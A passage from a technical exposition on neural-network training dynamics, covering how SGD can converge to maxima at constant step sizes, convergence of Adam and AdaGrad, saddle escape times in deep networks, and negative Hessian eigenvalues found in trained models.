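Pierfrancesco Beneventano had earlier shown that reshuffling pushes the weights away from a saddle if the average of ∇²Lᵢ∇Lᵢ over the examples has a component along an escape direction. This condition often fails, as in the three-weight example, where the average is (0, 0, 1), which points along the line of saddles. The reverse order of the examples leads to (0.01, −0.01, 0.989), so the components that could lead away from the saddle cancel when averaged over the two orders.

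### A maximum that attracts the weights

All these avoidance theorems require shrinking steps. At a constant step size, SGD can converge to a maximum from every start.

In an example with one weight w, each mini-batch has loss 0.45w² or −0.5w² with equal probability. A mini-batch step of size η therefore multiplies w by 1 − 0.9η or by 1 + η. The average loss is −0.025w², which has a maximum at 0. Gradient descent on the average loss multiplies w by 1 + 0.05η at each step, so it escapes the maximum from any nonzero starting point at every step size.

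Under SGD, the logarithm of |w| is a sum of independent random terms, whose mean is

μ = ½ln(1 − 0.9η) + ½ln(1 + η) = ½ln(1 + 0.1η − 0.9η²).

By the law of large numbers, ln|w| divided by the number of steps tends to μ. If μ is negative, w converges to 0 with probability one, and if μ is positive, |w| grows without limit. μ changes sign where 0.1η = 0.9η², at η = 1/9. For η between 1/9 and 1, the weight converges to the maximum at 0 from every start, and for η below 1/9 it escapes from every start except 0.

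| Step size η | Two factors | \|w\| after 500 steps of each kind, from w = 1 | Mean of w after 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.955 and 1.05 | 3.9 | 12 |
| 0.2 | 0.82 and 1.2 | 0.0003 | 21,000 |
| 0.5 | 0.55 and 1.5 | 2 · 10^(−42) | 5 · 10^10 |

The mean of w grows even where almost every run converges to 0, because w becomes enormous in a few runs. Tracking only the mean would therefore lead to the wrong conclusion that w typically escapes from 0.

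Ziyin, Li and colleagues (2021) derive the general criterion in *SGD with a Constant Large Learning Rate Can Converge to Local Maxima*. If each step multiplies the weight w by 1 − ηx, where x is random, then w converges to 0 in probability when the mean of ln|1 − ηx| is negative. The example above is their two-point example with a = −1/9 and a rescaled step size. Their formulas also imply that when η exceeds about 1.55, w overshoots so far that it escapes again. In their simplest case, one of the two factors is 0, so the probability that w is still non-zero after t steps is 2^(−t).

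The average loss in this example has no minimum, but adding w⁴/4 to both losses creates two minima, at about ±0.22. With η = 0.5, every start with |w| below 1.4 still leads to the maximum at 0, because the extra term makes both factors smaller in absolute value within that range.

The two-weight network behaves the same way if its data conflict, for example if the input 1 appears twice, with targets 1 and −0.9. The minima of the average loss are the points with ab = 0.05, and the origin is a strict saddle. Near the origin, a step on the first example multiplies a + b by 1 + η and a − b by 1 − η, while a step on the second multiplies them by 1 − 0.9η and 1 + 0.9η. For η between 1/9 and 1, the mean logarithm of the multiplier is negative for both a + b and a − b. SGD therefore converges to the saddle with probability close to one if it starts close enough to the origin.

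Shrinking the step size over time removes the problem. The mean logarithm is positive once η_k is below 1/9, and it is about 0.05η_k for small steps. If the steps have an infinite sum and their squares have a finite sum, the means add up to infinity while the total random variation around them stays finite, so |w| grows without limit. Reshuffling at a constant step size doesn't help, because every pass then multiplies w by exactly (1 − 0.9η)(1 + η).

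### Adam and AdaGrad

Adam, the most popular optimiser for large networks, keeps two running averages for each weight, one of its gradients and one of their squares. It moves the weight by η times the first average, divided by ε plus the square root of the second. The decay rates β₁ and β₂ set how slowly old values fade from the two averages.

*Unified convergence analysis for gradient descent optimization methods* (Ibragimov and Jentzen, 2026) proves convergence for Adam when each step uses the whole dataset. For fully connected networks with analytic activations and squared error, every run that stays bounded converges to a critical point if the size of the nth step is proportional to n^(−ν) with ¾ < ν ≤ 1. Earlier proofs of this kind required β₁ to change along with the step size, but this one allows any fixed decay rates below 1. The same theorem covers ten other methods, including RMSprop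 and AMSGrad, but not AdaGrad. At ν = 1, the bound on the remaining loss shrinks only as 1/ln n.

With random batches, Adam may converge to a point that isn't critical. Dereich, Do and colleagues (2025), in *Adam symmetry theorem*, study the loss ‖θ − X‖² for data X that take one of two values. Its minimum is at the mean of X. SGD with suitably shrinking steps converges there, but Adam does so for every batch size only if the data are symmetric, which here means that the two values are equally likely or identical.

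This happens because a large gradient also enlarges the denominator in Adam's update, which reduces the gradient's influence. In the extreme case where both of Adam's averages contain only the latest gradient and ε is negligible, every step has the same length. If X is 0 nine times out of ten and 1 otherwise, the weight then drifts to the median, 0, instead of the mean, 0.1.

In general, if Adam converges, its limit is a point where the average Adam step is zero. For strongly convex losses and bounded runs, Dereich and colleagues show that with large enough batches the remaining error is at most of order (1 − β₂)/M, where M is the batch size, so the error is small when β₂ is near 1. The error is zero where every example's gradient is zero, because the average Adam step is also zero there.

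AMSGrad's designers introduced it as a variant of Adam after finding simple convex problems on which Adam fails to converge. Ziyin and colleagues show that AMSGrad, too, can converge to a local maximum.

AdaGrad divides each gradient by the square root of ε plus the sum of that weight's squared gradients so far. On the whole dataset, saddle avoidance follows from the theorem of Musat and Boumal on unstable fixed points if every weight has its own random ε. Let the list A contain these sums, including ε. One step with gradient g is, weight by weight,

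A ← A + g² and θ ← θ − ηg/√A.

If θ converges, then A stays finite. If an entry of A grew without limit, the first-order decreases in the loss would total at least η times the growth of √A, while the second-order corrections would total only a multiple of ln A. The loss would then fall without limit, which is impossible if θ converges. So whenever θ converges, the pair (θ, A) converges to a fixed point.

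At a strict saddle with Hessian H, the derivative of the update in θ is I − ηA^(−1/2)H, which has an eigenvalue above 1. The determinant of the full derivative is a polynomial in η that equals 1 at η = 0, so the update is non-singular for almost every η. So for almost every η, start and choice of the ε's, AdaGrad doesn't converge to a strict saddle. The argument doesn't cover the usual practice of using one ε for all the weights, because such choices form a set of measure zero.

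The same proof fails for Adam, which takes the square root of a running average of squared gradients. When training uses the whole dataset, that average is zero at every critical point, and the square root is not differentiable at zero.

*Non-convergence to global minimizers in data driven supervised deep learning* (2024) gives conditions under which SGD and Adam fail to reach a global minimum of a ReLU network's loss, and shows that AdaGrad also meets these conditions.

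Achour and colleagues trained a linear network using Adam at its default settings, starting 10,000 runs near a strict saddle and 10,000 near a non-strict one. The runs that started near the strict saddle quickly fell below its loss, while those that started near the non-strict saddle stayed on a plateau for many more epochs.

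## How long escape takes, and where training is when it stops

The theorems about saddles describe the limit as training time goes to infinity. A path that is certain to leave a saddle can take longer to do so than any real training run lasts. A run may therefore end with its weights at a minimum, near a saddle or still moving.

### Small weights and depth

Take a linear network with N layers and one weight per layer, with input 1 and target 1, and start every weight at the same small positive number s. The weights stay equal, and their common value w follows

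dw/dt = w^(N−1) · (1 − w^N).

While w is small, the factor in parentheses is close to 1, so w takes a time of about ln(1/s) to become large with two layers and about 1/((N−2)·s^(N−2)) with N > 2 layers. The second formula gives 1/s for three layers and 1/(2s²) for four. The table gives the exact time at which the network's output reaches ½.

| Starting weight s | Two layers | Three layers | Four layers |
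|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.3 | 9.1 | 49.7 |
| 0.01 | 4.6 | 99 | 5,000 |
| 0.001 | 6.9 | 999 | 500,000 |

With η = 0.1, the middle row corresponds to about 46, 1,000 and 50,000 steps. In the two-layer network the origin is a strict saddle, and w grows at a constant relative rate of 1. In deeper networks the relative rate is w^(N−2), so smaller weights grow more slowly.

The loss barely changes during the wait. In the four-layer network with s = 0.01, it falls only from 0.5 to 0.4999 by time 4,950, and nearly all of the drop comes in the last 1% of the time.

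The power of s doesn't depend on the weights being equal. Near the origin, the gradient of an N-layer network is approximately homogeneous of degree N − 1, so if every starting weight is ten times smaller, the path has the same shape and takes 10^(N−2) times as long. *Learning Neural Networks by Neuron Pursuit* (Kumar and Haupt, 2025) gives the corresponding result for homogeneous networks with L layers, which include ReLU networks without biases. Weights that start at size δ stay that size for a time of order 1/δ^(L−2), while turning towards a fixed direction.

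### Escape times in non-linear networks

Rawal and DeWeese (2026), in *A Theory of Saddle Escape in Deep Nonlinear Networks*, extend the calculation to networks with smooth activations such as tanh and GELU, trained by gradient flow on squared error. In their setting the first r layers start at a small scale ε and the others at ordinary size. The network has a single output y, and Γ is the length of the average of y·x over the data, which measures how strongly the target correlates with the input. The time to escape from the neighbourhood of the origin is then of order

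- 1/Γ if r = 1,
- ln(1/ε)/Γ if r = 2,
- 1/(Γ·ε^(r−2)) if r is 3 or more.

The number of layers that start small therefore determines the power of ε in the escape time, whatever the total depth. A ten-layer network in which only the first two layers start small escapes in a time logarithmic in 1/ε.

The proof uses an approximate form of the conservation law for the squared norms of adjacent layers. With a smooth activation σ, the difference between these squared norms changes at a rate that depends on zσ′(z) − σ(z), where z is the input to a unit. For tanh this expression is about −⅔z³, which is negligible while z is small. The small layers therefore grow together, and the escape reduces to the growth of one number, as in the chain of equal weights.

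Rawal and DeWeese compared the law with simulated gradient flow for r from 1 to 6. For each r, they fitted one constant at the smallest starting scale and used it to predict the escape times at the other scales. With r = 4, the predicted times differ by a factor of 38 between the smallest and largest scales they tabulate, but the ratio of measured to predicted time varies by less than 10% for tanh, GELU and SiLU. When they also varied the target and the input distribution, predictions based on Γ missed the measured times by 0.8% on average, while predictions based on three measures that ignored cancellation between parts of the target missed by 38% to 49%. The agreement held on images from MNIST and CIFAR-10, and with gradient descent and SGD in place of gradient flow.

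The theory covers only the first escape, and it requires Γ to be positive. For example, if the inputs are symmetric about zero and the target is x², the average of y·x is zero. Higher-order terms must then drive the escape, on a different timescale.

### Chains of saddles

Training from small weights often passes several saddles in turn. One example is the pair of ReLU units that first learns the average direction of its teacher. Kumar and Haupt observed such sequences in deeper networks, with a new group of units becoming active at each saddle, but proofs for the whole course of training exist only in special cases.

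Gradient descent can take far longer to get past a chain of saddles than a single one. In 2017 Simon Du and co-authors constructed a smooth function on which gradient descent from a random start takes a number of steps that grows exponentially with the number of variables. All the function's saddles are strict, so almost every start still leads to a minimum eventually.

In a simplified version, the path must pass d saddles, one for each coordinate. At the k-th saddle the loss curves down along xₖ with curvature −1 and up along all later coordinates with curvature 1, and the path moves on when xₖ reaches 1. If every coordinate starts at 0.1, the first escape takes ln 10, or 2.3 units of time. Meanwhile x₂ shrinks from 0.1 to 0.01, so the second escape takes 4.6 units. By then x₃ has shrunk to 0.0001, and the third takes 9.2. Each escape takes twice as long as the one before, and thirty escapes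 take about 2.5 billion units in total. The measure-zero theorem assumes exact arithmetic. In ordinary double-precision arithmetic, x₁₀ becomes so small that the computer rounds it to zero, and gradient descent then stays at the tenth saddle forever.

Noise limits how long each escape takes. If a random displacement of size 0.0001 shifts each coordinate whenever the path reaches a saddle, the first two escapes still take about 2.3 and 4.6 units, but later ones take only about 9.2 each. Thirty escapes take about 265 units in total. Du and co-authors proved that gradient descent with such perturbations needs only polynomially many steps on their function.

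Chi Jin and co-authors proved a general bound in the same year. Their method adds a small random displacement when the gradient is small, and it finds a point with gradient norm at most ε and no curvature below −√(ρε), where ρ bounds how fast the Hessian changes. The number of steps grows as 1/ε² and only as a power of the logarithm of the number of weights. Like the early avoidance theorems, the bound assumes a Lipschitz gradient, which network losses lack. The point it finds may also be far from any minimum. In the four-layer chain with all weights at 0.01, the gradient norm is 2·10^(−6) and the lowest curvature is −0.0003. On any region that includes the minimum at (1, 1, 1, 1), ρ is at least 3, so with ε = 2·10^(−6) the guarantee allows curvature as low as −0.0024. The starting point therefore already meets both conditions, although its loss is ½.

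Ordinary networks need not contain chains like Du's, in which the early saddles push the later coordinates towards zero. For example, when a two-layer linear network learns the target diag(2, 1) and both weight matrices start at 0.01 times the identity, the entry 2 emerges after about 2.5 units of time and the entry 1 after 4.6. The weights for the second entry grow at the same rate near the origin as near the saddle diag(2, 0), so learning the first entry does not delay the second.

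### Negative curvature at the end of training

Researchers who computed Hessians of trained networks nearly always found negative eigenvalues. The Hessian at a local minimum has none, so in those cases training had not ended at one.

Sagun, Evci and colleagues (2017), in *Empirical Analysis of the Hessian of Over-Parametrized Neural Networks*, computed exact Hessians for networks of a few thousand weights, most of them with two hidden layers of 30 units and trained on artificial clusters of points. They continued training long after the loss had stopped falling noticeably, and the Hessians still had negative eigenvalues, orders of magnitude smaller than the largest positive ones. On 1,000 MNIST images, widening the hidden layers from 10 units to 70 did not change the share of negative eigenvalues. They concluded that training had not yet reached a local minimum and might take a very long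 time, possibly exponentially long, to reach one.

Sankar and Balasubramanian (2017) reached a stronger conclusion in *Are Saddles Good Enough for Deep Learning?*, that deep networks converge to saddles. Their MNIST network had 19,885 weights and one hidden layer of 25 ReLU units. After training with momentum, the Hessian of the loss had 2,383 negative eigenvalues and 15,877 positive ones. It had 2,274 negative eigenvalues after training with Adam and 3,123 after training with AdaGrad.

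These counts don't show that training converged, because it stopped when the error changed by less than a small threshold from one epoch to the next. Such a rule would stop training the four-layer chain at once, since its loss initially falls by 4·10^(−12) per unit of time.

In *Negative eigenvalues of the Hessian in deep neural networks* (2019), Alain, Le Roux and Manzagol measured how much the loss could still fall along directions of negative curvature. They trained a convolutional ReLU network with 3.3 million weights on MNIST, computed the Hessian's most extreme eigenvalues at several stages and searched along each eigenvector for the lowest loss. The largest reductions in loss from a single direction came from negative curvature. The available reduction shrank during training along directions of positive curvature, but not along those of negative curvature.

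The direction with the most negative curvature at step 2,500 had positive curvature at many other steps. This does not look like a path staying near one saddle, where the escape direction would remain fixed.

Cai, Huang and colleagues (2026) also found negative curvature in language-model training. *Does LLM Pre-Training Typically Occur at the Edge of Stability?* reports measurements at more than 3,000 checkpoints from over 100 training runs of GPT-style models with 43 to 787 million weights. The smallest eigenvalue was negative throughout pre-training. After warm-up, in which the learning rate rises from zero, its magnitude was less than a tenth of the largest positive eigenvalue.

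They used AdamW, a version of Adam with weight decay, and rescaled the Hessian by AdamW's step size for each weight. This changes the sizes of the eigenvalues but not how many are negative. They also avoided a bias in earlier work, which often computed the Hessian on a single mini-batch. The smallest eigenvalue of a mini-batch Hessian is on average at or below that of the full Hessian, so the mini-batch loss can have negative curvature where the full loss has none.

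*Hessian Spectral Analysis at Foundation Model Scale* (2026) reports very large negative Hessian eigenvalues for OpenAI's open-weight model with 120 billion parameters, measured on text from the wikitext-2 dataset. This result is harder to interpret because OpenAI has not published the model's training data, and a minimum of the training loss need not be a minimum of the loss on other text.

*A Fine-Grained Analysis of the LoRA Fine-Tuning Landscape* (2026) compares three selections of training data on a language-inference task, using LoRA, which freezes a model's weights and trains small matrices added to them. It examines the Hessian only within 24 chosen directions. With balanced data, this restricted Hessian had no negative eigenvalues at the end of any of three runs, while the other two selections left 3.00 and 4.33 on average. The full Hessian has at least as many negative eigenvalues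 as the restricted one, so it may still have some with balanced data.

### Negative eigenvalues beside a minimum

A negative Hessian eigenvalue doesn't imply that a saddle is near if the gradient isn't zero. In the two-weight network, the Hessian on the line a = b has eigenvalues 3a² − 1 and 1 − a². At (1.01, 1.01), the loss is 0.0002 and the global minimum (1, 1) is 0.014 away, yet the smaller eigenvalue is −0.02.

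Wei and Schwab (2019), in *How Noise Affects the Hessian Spectrum in Overparameterized Neural Networks*, propose an explanation for the negative curvature in trained networks. Suppose the minima form a valley whose steepness varies along its floor, for instance L = ½x²·λ(z), where z is the position along the floor and λ(z) is the curvature across the valley. On the floor, x and the curvature along z are both zero. If mini-batch noise keeps x away from zero, the curvature along z is ½x²·λ″(z), which is negative wherever λ″ is. This negative curvature and the loss both scale with x², so they should shrink together.

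To test this, Wei and Schwab trained a network of 6,220 weights on 500 MNIST images with full-batch gradient descent. They then continued training with different batch sizes and learning rates, which made the loss settle at different levels. The sum of the negative eigenvalues was proportional to the loss, and the fitted line passed almost exactly through zero. This supports their explanation for this small network, but their formula assumes a straight valley. Where the valley bends, as along ab = 1, the negative eigenvalue can scale with the square root of the loss instead.

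### Weights that keep moving

Other experiments tracked the weights instead of the curvature. Lipton (2016), in *Stuck in a What?*, found that the weights were still moving a long way through flat regions when the loss appeared to have converged. Jingzhao Zhang and co-authors (2022) reported the same at larger scale, training ResNet-101, an image classifier, on ImageNet and a Transformer-XL language model on WikiText-103. The training loss levelled off, but the gradient of the full loss did not approach zero, so the weights had not reached a critical point. They suggested that the distribution of the weights over time settles although the weights themselves do not. Chandramoorthy, Loukas and colleagues (2022), in *On the generalization of learning algorithms that do not converge*, build a theory of generalisation on this picture, in which SGD oscillates indefinitely.

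Some of the movement comes from weights growing slowly towards infinity. *Dissecting a Small Artificial Neural Network* (2025) follows a sigmoid network that learns the exclusive-or function. Its loss falls towards zero after about 80,000 epochs, but the weights keep changing steadily in the same directions, because no finite weights reach zero loss. *Dynamical stability and chaos in artificial neural network trajectories along training* (2024) describes a similar slow drift away from the origin with cross-entropy loss.

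Weight decay stops this growth, but together with normalisation layers it can create another obstacle. *Understanding the unstable convergence of gradient descent* (2022) considers a loss with weight decay for a network whose output does not change when some group of weights v is rescaled. Such a loss has no critical point with v ≠ 0, because shrinking v lowers the penalty without changing the rest of the loss.

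Finite steps then keep the weights moving. Let g be the gradient of the unpenalised loss with respect to v. It is perpendicular to v, so one step of gradient descent gives

‖v_new‖² = (1 − ηλ)²·‖v‖² + η²·‖g‖².

Weight decay shrinks v and the gradient step lengthens it, so ‖v‖ can stay constant only if ‖g‖² is about 2λ‖v‖²/η, which is not zero. For example, with λ = 0.01, η = 0.1 and ‖v‖ = 1, the gradient norm has to stay near 0.45.

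Critical points do exist in practice because layer normalisation has a small ε in its denominator. According to the 2022 analysis, they occur only where the normalised signal is about as small as ε, and the sharpness there is of order 1/ε. Gradient descent therefore cannot settle at one unless η is of order ε.

### Telling the explanations apart

These observations fit three explanations. Training may have stopped just short of a minimum, it may be leaving a saddle too slowly to notice, or it may never converge at its step size or batch size. Neither the final loss nor a single Hessian distinguishes them. The most informative test is to continue from the final weights, using the whole training set and steps small enough that the loss falls at every step, and to track the gradient norm, the smallest Hessian eigenvalue and the weights.

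Two starts with almost the same smallest eigenvalue show what this test can reveal.

| Start | Smallest eigenvalue at first | After 5 units of gradient flow | Loss at first | Loss after 5 units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two layers, both weights 1.01 | −0.020 | −9·10^(−7) | 0.0002 | 4·10^(−13) |
| Four layers, all weights 0.08 | −0.019 | −0.021 | 0.49996 | 0.49995 |

In the two-layer network, the negative eigenvalue goes to zero along with the gradient, as expected near a minimum. In the four-layer network, the negative eigenvalue persists, and the output reaches ½ at time 78.

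If noise or large steps caused the movement, the weights should settle during the continuation and start moving again when the original settings return. If the weights are diverging to infinity, their norm keeps rising, and a small weight decay stops the growth.

Near a strict saddle, the measurements also predict how long to continue. Let −β be the smallest eigenvalue and g the component of the gradient along its eigenvector. As long as the loss is nearly quadratic, the displacement from the saddle along that direction is |g|/β and grows as e^(βt), so it reaches size D after

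(1/β) · ln(βD/|g|).

With β = 0.001 and |g| = 10^(−6), reaching D = 1 takes about 6,900 units of time, or 69,000 steps of size 0.1. If training is continued for less time than that and does not escape, this is not evidence that it has reached a minimum.

*Simplicity bias and optimization threshold in two-layer ReLU networks* (2024) contains a partial version of this test. The training loss of a network trained on 8,000 examples at a learning rate of 0.01 stalled at about 0.082. When training continued with a decaying learning rate, the loss settled slightly above 0.0815. Instability at the large learning rate therefore did not cause the stall, and the paper attributes it to a spurious stationary point. But a decaying learning rate also limits how far the weights can move, so the experiment does not rule out a slow escape.

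Researchers have to estimate a language model's gradient and Hessian from a sample of the training text, which limits how small a negative eigenvalue they can detect. Cai and colleagues found that a large enough cut in the learning rate takes training well below the threshold of instability for the rest of the run. Negative curvature remained common across the learning rates and batch sizes they tried, so instability from large steps is unlikely to be the whole explanation for it in language models.

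Continuing training for any finite time cannot show with certainty that it has reached a minimum. With all four weights at 0.001, the four-layer chain has a gradient norm of 2·10^(−9) and a smallest Hessian eigenvalue of −3·10^(−6), and its loss stays within 10^(−8) of ½ for 99% of the time before it escapes. In a large model, sampling error would hide numbers this small, so the chain would look converged for nearly 500,000 units of time.
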